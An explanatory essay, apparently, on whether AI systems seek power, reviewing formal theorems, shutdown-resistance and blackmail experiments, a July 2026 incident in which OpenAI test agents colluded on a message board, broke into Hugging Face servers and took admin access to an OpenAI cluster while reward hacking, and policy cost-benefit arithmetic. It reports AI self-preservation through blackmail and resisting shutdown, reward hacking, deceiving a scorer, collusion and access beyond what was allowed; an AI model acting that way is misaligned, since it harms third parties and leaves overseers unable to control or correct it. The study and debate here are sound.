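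One natural argument for the conjecture is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open and has to stop people from closing them off. Thorstad replies that people like to keep their options open too, and very few would destroy civilization to do it. He also shares Gallow's doubt that eliminating humanity would give an agent more options. In the model, power is just a good position for achieving one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to seek it.

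An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to describing a takeover. As Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the theorem models a universe divided into regions and an agent that moves resources among them to maximize the sum of its utilities across all regions. The agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. This would be terrible for us if Earth were such a region. But that catastrophe follows from the assumption that the agent cares too little about what happens on Earth, and people who doubt the strong thesis want a reason to believe that assumption.

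### Whether a count can predict behavior

Thorstad's last objection is that counting permutations doesn't tell us how any particular agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, helping her is best in only a quarter of the permutations, but that doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

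Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives equal weight to every permutation, although designers are more likely to choose some than others and usually try to choose good ones. They answer that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorems don't establish. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad notes that a result that leaves out designers' choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment.

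His argument is weaker when he predicts what training would produce. He expects a superintelligent agent trained on imperfect data to conclude reliably that its own shutdown is better than disempowering humanity. This is also a claim about engineering, and he has no theorem for it.

Turner has become more critical of his early work. A critic once told him that it was misguided to think about optimal policies, because they would be impossibly complex in anything like the real world. Turner defended them as a useful simplification, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the advice had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to goals that an agent represents internally.

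Turner also believes the paper confused reward with what a trained agent wants. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that rewards during training reinforce whatever thinking led to them. If an AI system never thought about seizing the button that delivers its rewards, training can't have reinforced such thoughts, so we shouldn't assume it will seize the button later. If he is right, we can't count the goals trained agents will have by counting reward functions, and Cohen and colleagues' warning about agents that take control of their own rewards would apply to fewer real systems.

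### Suboptimal agents and trained agents

Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. The agent only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that whenever its settings lead it to choose the option that gives it less power, someone could rearrange those settings so that it chose the option that gives it more.

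The simplest example in "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" is a Pac-Man player who can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and the ghost gets the 10 in two of them. An agent that maximizes utility therefore avoids the ghost in the other four. Many other kinds of agent show a similar tendency, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. An agent that chooses the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

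This helps explain why weak systems may show no sign of seeking power. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older algorithm called DQN isn't good enough at exploring to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it anywhere else. A newer algorithm, Go-Explore, can explore much more of the game, and different rewards could probably send it to many different places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and will produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward. Companies do want systems they can direct to almost any task. But "most" here counts the possible settings without weighing how likely a company is to choose each one, and companies will choose with some care. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results are not concerning if the AI is aligned with human interests.

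*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals that fit an agent's behavior in training. Its example is an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels that always had a coin at the far end. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit the agent's behavior in training. On levels with the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

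Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either accept shutdown or go on to other states. Suppose there are n states it could keep returning to. For any goal that favors shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these n states gives a goal that favors avoiding shutdown. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the agent never visited any of these states in training. They conclude that the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit. That is 75 percent with three such states, as in the garden example, and 90 percent with nine.

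This partly answers the complaint that the earlier count ignored training. But it assumes that the agent learns a goal, and that it is equally likely to learn any goal that fits. It also assumes that no rewards are negative, because an agent facing repeated penalties might prefer shutdown. Finally, it assumes that the new situation is so different that the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training. That describes a language model poorly, since its training data includes a lot of text about computers being turned off. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold.

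### Tarsney's three grades of convergence

Each of these models assumes that an agent adds up rewards over time, or makes other fairly specific assumptions about its goals or environment. Tarsney looks for a more general result. His agent moves through a finite decision tree to a final outcome. Some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and the agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility. By Tarsney's definition, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider set of lotteries.

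To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney gives it random utilities. Any pattern of utilities is as likely as the same pattern with the outcomes swapped, no range of patterns is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then distinguishes three grades of convergence, which describe how such an agent chooses between two options when one gives it more power:

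- Weak convergence: it is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other one.
- Strict convergence: it is more likely to choose the more powerful option.
- Absolute convergence: it chooses the more powerful option with probability 1.

The grade of convergence depends on what it means for one set of lotteries to be wider than another. In Proposition 1, option A offers every lottery that option B offers and at least one more. A can't be worse than B, and for some goals it is better, so a random agent is more likely to choose A. The convergence is therefore strict, but it isn't absolute, because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries.

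In Proposition 2, A extends B's set in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. The agent can improve on the best lottery in B by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and A still contains the improved lottery. A is therefore better for every goal, and the convergence is absolute. The agent would even accept a small enough risk to get A.

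Tarsney thinks these results vindicate some of the items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, which it could usually also have had by surviving and doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as wide a set of lotteries. Free information can't narrow the set either, because the agent can always ignore it.

One set of lotteries rarely contains another, however. Someone who goes into politics gains influence but gives up a quiet private life. Proposition 3 therefore allows relabeling, as Turner and colleagues do, so that A only has to offer a relabeled copy of B's lotteries and something more. This gives only weak convergence. Suppose that B gives the agent a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. A lets it choose between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A offers more choice,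 but outcome 3 has the same probability throughout, so all that matters is whether the agent prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. If it prefers outcome 1 it chooses B, and otherwise it chooses A. Each is equally likely. (Tarsney also proves that strict convergence returns if A extends the relabeled copy in every direction.)

### Why power often can't rank the options

To predict behavior from power alone, a regulator would need a way to rank any two options. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can support such predictions while we know so little about the agent's goals. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With ten outcomes, it compares two options. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other nine a 1/9 chance each. Option B lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each.

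An agent that values one outcome at 0 and every other outcome at 1 has an expected utility of 1 under A, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 11/12 under B. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 does better under B, which gives it a 1/4 chance of its favorite outcome, compared with 1/9 under A. So we can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may turn out to have limited value for prediction.

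The theorems are more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no situation is better than having such power. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because slightly changing the probabilities an agent can give to outcomes changes its expected utility only slightly. Most agents with randomly chosen goals will therefore be tempted by it unless they already expect to do well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. The theorems are much less useful when even the strongest agents can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking it is risky. Carlsmith similarly thinks the classic argument for AI power-seeking works best when takeover is very easy.

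Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. He also doesn't show that an agent that gains power must take it from others, though he finds it plausible that it must take at least some of it from them when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

### What a legislator could cite the theorems for

Mathematicians have not proved that advanced AI will seek power, and Turner and colleagues explicitly deny having proved this about superintelligent agents. Krakovna and Kramar's 90 percent figure for shutdown resistance is a share of the goals in a simplified model, so it does not show that 90 percent of AI systems would resist shutdown. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner later complained that some of the policy proposals then circulating in Washington seemed to rest on unsound arguments.

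A bill's preamble could accurately state that in several mathematical models, an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown under most of the goals it might have, even without a survival instinct. This is good support for requiring developers to build an off switch and test whether the system interferes with it, since a developer who has done neither can't assume the system won't resist shutdown. It is much weaker support for a ban, because the theorems don't show whether ordinary care in training would be enough to remove the tendency.

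Tarsney's work on near-absolute power is also relevant to rules about what people let AI systems control. Limiting an AI system's access to weapons, power grids or the computers that train its successors would make near-absolute power harder to reach, and so make the theorems less informative about what the system would do. A legislator could cite Tarsney on this point without claiming to know what any AI system wants.

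## What AI systems have done in experiments and in real incidents

The theorems describe agents with randomly chosen goals. Companies don't build AI systems that way, so researchers have to observe trained systems to learn whether they pursue power. In 2025, researchers published experiments in which language models resisted being shut down. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test.

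People cite these findings to support claims of very different strength. The claim that access and computing power would be useful to an agent with a job to do needs no experiment. A model taking access that nobody gave it is evidence for the pursuit claim, at least for that model in that situation. Evidence for the strong thesis would have to show a model willing to continue until people could never regain control, which is much harder to observe safely.

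### Blackmail in a fictional office

The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the researchers gave Claude 4 a set of invented emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

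The researchers also tried a version without any conflict of goals. They gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement had exactly the same goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail.

This version of the experiment shows the clearest self-preservation, but instrumental convergence explains it least well. An agent that cares only about getting a job done loses nothing when an equally loyal and more capable successor takes over. Some models wrote that they didn't trust the description of the successor, which fits the theory. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or cited an ethical rule permitting it, though nobody had given them one. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

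*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind with earlier attempts to teach apes human language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and by the late 1970s researchers thought they were close to talking with animals. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his own chimp, Nim. One of Nim's sentences was sixteen signs long, nearly all of them requests for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it.

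Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticize the evidence that AI systems scheme against people, though they don't deny that it may happen. They say that much of the evidence is anecdotal, that many studies have no proper control condition, and that nobody has said clearly what would count as scheming rather than following instructions. In one study, for example, researchers counted how often models cheated at chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. But the researchers' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just have been poor play.

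Critics of the blackmail study object that its designers closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often one would do so in an ordinary office. The critics compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to shoot people on stage is no evidence of how he behaves at home.

Critics who compare the models to actors are right about the rates. The comparison is less reassuring, because an actor's performance does no real harm. A model that is only playing a blackmailer still sends the email if somebody has connected it to a real email account.

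### Tests of shutdown resistance

At Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler test. They asked thirteen models to solve math problems, fetching them one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

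In this version of the test, the models had no instruction to put shutdown first, so it isn't very surprising that they kept working. Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 percent when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its current task, and 2 percent when it was told that shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction".

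Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that confusing instructions had led models to resist shutdown in an earlier test. They built a similar test and read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they warned it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied immediately in 84 percent of runs. In the rest, it was usually trying to finish the math or save its progress, and its reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. The team then told Gemini that shutdown took precedence and that it could comply by continuing to request the next problem. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied when the message added that a newer model would replace it and that its own copy would be deleted.

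The same clear instructions also ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini. All three models complied every time the shutdown request came after they had finished the math. The team didn't test Grok 4, which had continued to resist the longest despite Palisade's instructions.

These results count heavily against the idea that the models had a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on one. His chess robot resists being switched off only because it still has games to play. Much as his argument predicts, the models avoided shutdown when it would interrupt the task and accepted it when the task was done. They also followed an instruction that ranked shutdown above the task, so completing the task clearly wasn't their only goal.

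How reassuring this is depends on whether general instructions work as well as specific ones. Developers could rule out every dangerous means at once if a model reliably obeyed the instruction "never do anything we would object to if we fully understood it." If they have to name each means, as the successful instructions named shutdown, they will eventually forget one. The math test doesn't show whether a general instruction would work as well.

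Thorstad grants that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and he doesn't expect critics to dispute that some future models will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this is good evidence that they would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. The math test was a single task in which nobody was at risk, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer. He is right that the claim about catastrophe needs separate evidence. A model that cares even a little about people has a much better reason to accept shutdown when lives depend on it than when only a math problem is at stake.

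Models may also resist the shutdown of other models. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires survival to be useful for achieving a goal. If models are copying a human habit of sticking together, engineers will need a reliable off switch even if the theory of instrumental goals is wrong.

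### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Researchers had scripted all of these scenarios. Nobody scripted what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, and the consequences were real.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and its instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access.

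Many of the problems had no known solution. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed during the incident.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

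On July 8, an agent that had concluded its problem was impossible left a request for help on an internal server meant for installing software. Other agents found it and replied. By July 13, roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 10, one agent found working credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. They were for Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. The break-in began the next day, and about 700 agents took part.

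OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. From then until July 19, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring then raised an alert, and the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models the next day.

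There had been earlier signs. In May, agents in training had begun leaving one another notes on the same server, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed by the end of the month. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it.

### How the agents worked together

The agents divided up the work, and some specialized in assigning it. One coordinator had a much larger computing budget than the agent whose project it took over. METR estimates that it issued about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Agents developed ways to claim jobs, ask others to hold off, and veto plans. They later adopted digital signatures, after one agent accidentally impersonated another. These procedures didn't always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections,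 and went ahead when nobody replied.

Some of these agents readily put their own runs at risk, contrary to the expectation that AI systems will always protect themselves. The group needed experiments to get some of the information it wanted, and those experiments were likely to crash the agent that tried them. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, or whose chances of passing already seemed poor, and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with plenty of budget left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another volunteered for a risky test and was not heard from again, and others then warned the group not to repeat the test.

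Instrumental convergence predicts only that an agent will tend to preserve itself when survival serves its goals. If these agents had come to care about the group's success, they sometimes had good reason to give up their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the cooperation to training in which some agents were meant to work together. The company thinks the habit spread to situations where it didn't belong.

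A group of short-lived agents can pursue a plan that outlasts any of them. The first organizer on the message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same problem, and the newcomer continued the project. One of Carlsmith's conditions for a rational takeover is that the AI cares about outcomes over a long enough period. An agent that runs for a few days may seem unlikely to meet that condition, but the handover also makes short run times less reassuring.

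### What their reasoning showed

METR's investigators read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and the investigators found no case in which one decided that the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings differ from early reports such as Fortune (2026), which said in late July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

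Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. According to OpenAI, some agents saw what was happening on the board, called it unethical and left. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. Between three and six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

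METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
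| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR warns that its staff didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of the transcripts and was sometimes too charitable to the agents. A model's written reasoning also may not match what produced its behavior. Despite these limits, it is fairly clear that nearly all of the agents were interested in the test and how to pass it, and that about two-thirds were also interested in access that could be useful for many things.

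### Chasing a score or gathering resources

OpenAI's main explanation is reward hacking. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and they had learned in training that cheating can earn a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings for forbidden access more and more often as the run went on. In another case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely.

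Outside experts interpreted the incident similarly but disagreed about the word "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said the agent had done what it was asked to do, and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had malicious goals of its own. He also pointed out that breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

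The other reading is that this was the pursuit claim coming true. Agents with a narrow assignment went after internet access, credentials, computing infrastructure and administrator rights, which are close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted capable agents would seek. OpenAI itself reported that some agents "stopped reasoning about what would help them complete their own task" and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the Hugging Face attack would help them, and joined in the broad hope of finding something interesting.

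These readings are compatible because "reward hacking" describes the agents' goal, a passing score, while "resource-gathering" describes the means they used to reach it. Instrumental convergence is a claim about means, so an agent that breaks into a company to pass an exam is a better example of it than one whose goal is to harm the company.

The exam also shows how a limited goal can lead agents to gather a lot of resources. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to all their problems. They didn't rely on these answers because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted flaw. The scorer didn't check this, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. This makes Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps recounting its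 paperclips more plausible. Sharadin's point that a dollar is as good as a million for buying gum applies only if the agent is confident that the dollar will be accepted.

A third possibility, between these two readings, is that the agents collected access out of habit, because probing for it had earned rewards in training, and not because they worked out that it would be useful. Turner would expect something like this, because he thinks rewards reinforce the thinking that led to them. The aimless joining that METR describes fits this explanation quite well. Both habit and deliberate reasoning were probably involved, since other agents did weigh risks against benefits. One had prepared a trick that might reveal how the scorer worked, but dropped the plan after estimating a less than 5 percent chance that the trick would help it and perhaps a more than 20 percent risk that it would ruin its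 own run.

The difference matters to engineers because they can train away a habit by no longer rewarding it, while an agent that reasons about what is useful may find new methods that nobody thought to penalize. It matters less to Hugging Face, which would have faced the same cleanup in either case.

### Why this was not a bid for permanent control

The incident is good evidence that some current AI systems, under some conditions, pursue access they know they shouldn't have. It also fits part of Carlsmith's fourth premise, that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, though these agents were in a test and the damage was far below a trillion dollars.

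The agents' interest in Hugging Face depended on its being useful for the test, so the incident doesn't show that they wanted lasting control over anything. The coordinator with the large budget hoped that the company's servers might be connected to the software it had to attack, and it seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection. After Hugging Face revoked its credentials, METR found that remaining agents noted the loss of access and decided to wait or tell the others. The agents made great efforts to deceive the automated scorer, but there was only rare and weak evidence that they were trying to hide from people.

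An agent seeking permanent control would presumably have cared a good deal about whether humans noticed. A very capable schemer might have kept such thoughts out of its written reasoning, but these agents wrote openly about breaking rules, forging records and attacking a company, so it would be strange if they had hidden only a desire for permanent control.

METR's evidence has more important limits. OpenAI set July 13 as the end of the period under investigation, so METR didn't examine the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. That attack is in some ways more worrying, because it gave agents control over systems belonging to the company that was supposed to be controlling them. METR also had no mandate to investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, and it couldn't have tested this on the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

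The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic has described similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. This makes it hard to dismiss what happened in July as one company's bad luck. The pursuit claim now has evidence beyond thought experiments about chess robots, though the evidence so far is about particular models, mostly ones that companies had trained hard to finish tasks.

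### What falling rates imply

The three most capable models in Palisade's test resisted shutdown nearly every time at first. According to Thorstad, after Palisade added one instruction, GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether, while Grok 4 still resisted in most runs. This difference is some evidence against the view that such misbehavior comes with intelligence and that ordinary care can't reduce it, although the first result alone might suggest that resistance comes with ability.

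Newer models don't always behave worse than older ones. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found that later models behaved better than Mythos 5, though some of the improvement may not be real, because newer models more often treat their situation as a possible test.

However, OpenAI's technical report describes cheating, or reward hacking, as present in all current frontier language models. Cheating isn't the same as seeking power, because most cheats are shortcuts that give an agent no lasting access to anything. But the events of July showed that cheating can lead to power-seeking. OpenAI also found that the longer a model worked on ExploitGym, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the message board. A model that behaves well on short tasks may therefore behave worse on long ones.

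An improvement in one generation of models may not last. Unauthorized probing rose during OpenAI's training run because the training rewarded it, and the company didn't notice until it went back to look. Training can evidently push the tendency in either direction. A low rate in this year's model therefore reflects how one company trained it, and is weak evidence about the next model or one that a competitor trains in a hurry.

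A model's behavior depends on its setting as well as its training. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside systems while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This suggests that much of the danger came from conditions a company can change, and that the danger is greatest inside AI laboratories, where developers run their newest models with the fewest restrictions.

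A low rate of misbehavior can also mislead when many agents run at once. If one agent in a thousand would start looking for forbidden access on its own, a company running 20,000 agents should expect about 20 to do so. Those would be 20 small, separate problems if the agents couldn't communicate. But the agents involved in the July incident could, and one request for help on a shared server led to a group of 1,200. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined an effort that others had already begun, and tests that examine one agent at a time don't measure how many would join such an effort.

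## How likely a takeover must be before a rule is justified

Thorstad thinks policymakers are more concerned about existential risk from AI than the arguments for it justify. As one sign of that concern, he cites the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2024 to fund work on the risk. He thinks the argument from power-seeking is too weak to support this level of concern, and he has also challenged the other leading argument, which predicts that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses humans.

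He doesn't say how strong the argument has to be. Requiring proof would be unreasonable. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action on smoking and later regretted it. Green wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Most safety rules don't require a high probability of disaster either. Very few flights crash, but governments still require seat belts on planes because belts cost little and may save lives. But a chance slightly above zero can't be enough to justify every rule, since it would then justify banning flights.

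Different rules therefore require different probabilities of takeover to justify them. Showing convincingly that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of disempowering humanity would fall far short of establishing the strong thesis, but it might be enough to justify some laws.

### The break-even probability

A simple test compares a rule's expected benefit with its cost. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the rule, r the share of that risk the rule would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if

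p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability:

p = C / (rL)

If the real probability is higher than this, the rule pays for itself.

We can estimate L from the value American policymakers place on an existing life, about $10 million, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* There are roughly 340 million Americans, so the death of all of them would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion. This understates the loss because it leaves out everybody in other countries and in future generations. It also treats disempowerment as death, which may be too pessimistic, since in the mildest cases Bales describes, people keep comfortable lives and lose only their say over where civilization goes.

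Now consider three rules. Their costs and effects are illustrative, not estimates.

- A duty to report incidents costs $1 billion in total and removes a thousandth of the risk. Its break-even probability is $1 billion divided by $3.4 trillion, or about 0.03 percent.
- A licensing system costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. It breaks even at about 0.3 percent.
- A long halt costs $20 trillion in lost output and removes a fifth of the risk. It breaks even at about 2.9 percent.

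The halt does 200 times as much good as the reporting duty but costs 20,000 times as much, so a takeover must be 100 times as likely to justify it. Someone could support the reporting duty and oppose the halt without inconsistency.

### Changing the power-seeking premise

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Each assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of all six is their product:

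0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Together, the premises imply about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. If a critic accepts all of them except the fourth, on power-seeking, and lowers its probability from 65 to 20 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 1.6 percent.

Carlsmith's reasons for choosing 65 percent show what this critic would have to argue. By the fourth premise, he is already assuming that it is much easier to build systems that would seek power but look attractive to use than to build safe ones. He expects the less responsible companies and governments to use the power-seeking systems, and others to follow to avoid falling behind. He doesn't go higher mainly because people may respond to earlier, smaller accidents, the systems may be limited in their abilities or in how far ahead they plan, and nearly everyone has a reason to avoid a trillion-dollar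 mistake.

A critic who doubts instrumental convergence might more naturally lower the probability of the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build, or the fifth, on disempowerment, which Thorstad thinks requires the strong thesis. Also cutting the third from 40 to 20 percent brings the total to 0.8 percent, and then cutting the fifth from 40 to 10 percent brings it to 0.2 percent.

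| Rule (break-even probability) | Carlsmith's 2021 figures: 5.1% | Fourth premise cut: 1.6% | Third, fourth and fifth cut: 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty (0.03%) | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| Licensing (0.3%) | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Halt (2.9%) | Worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |

With these illustrative costs, doubting only the power-seeking premise is enough to reject the halt. Licensing stops being worth its cost only if a skeptic doubts several premises, and the reporting duty is justified even then. Some of these results would change under different assumptions. For example, a halt that cost $5 trillion would break even at a takeover probability of about 0.7 percent, so it would still be worth it at 1.6 percent.

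Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on his exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, so he would have supported this imaginary halt on some days and opposed it on others. The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. He would have added a percentage point or two to account for that.

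### Whose probability to use

Carlsmith has since become more worried, and in May 2022 he put the risk above 10 percent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he gives no new figure but says he is substantially more worried about misalignment than he thinks is typical at Anthropic.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of human extinction in September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Semafor reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really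 badly".

A 10 percent probability would be well above the threshold for justifying the halt. But these estimates are personal judgments, and they aren't all about the same event. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, while Carlsmith's is for permanent disempowerment by power-seeking AI within about fifty. Amodei's could cover almost any terrible outcome. Axios points out that when people at an AI laboratory say 10 percent, they may mean that they are extremely uncertain about an unprecedented technology.

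In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers at all. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic. Insurers use records of similar events, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology will develop and how people will govern it. That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good track record.

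A good forecasting record is weak evidence of skill at judging very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and the other identical except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably which was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting its risks.

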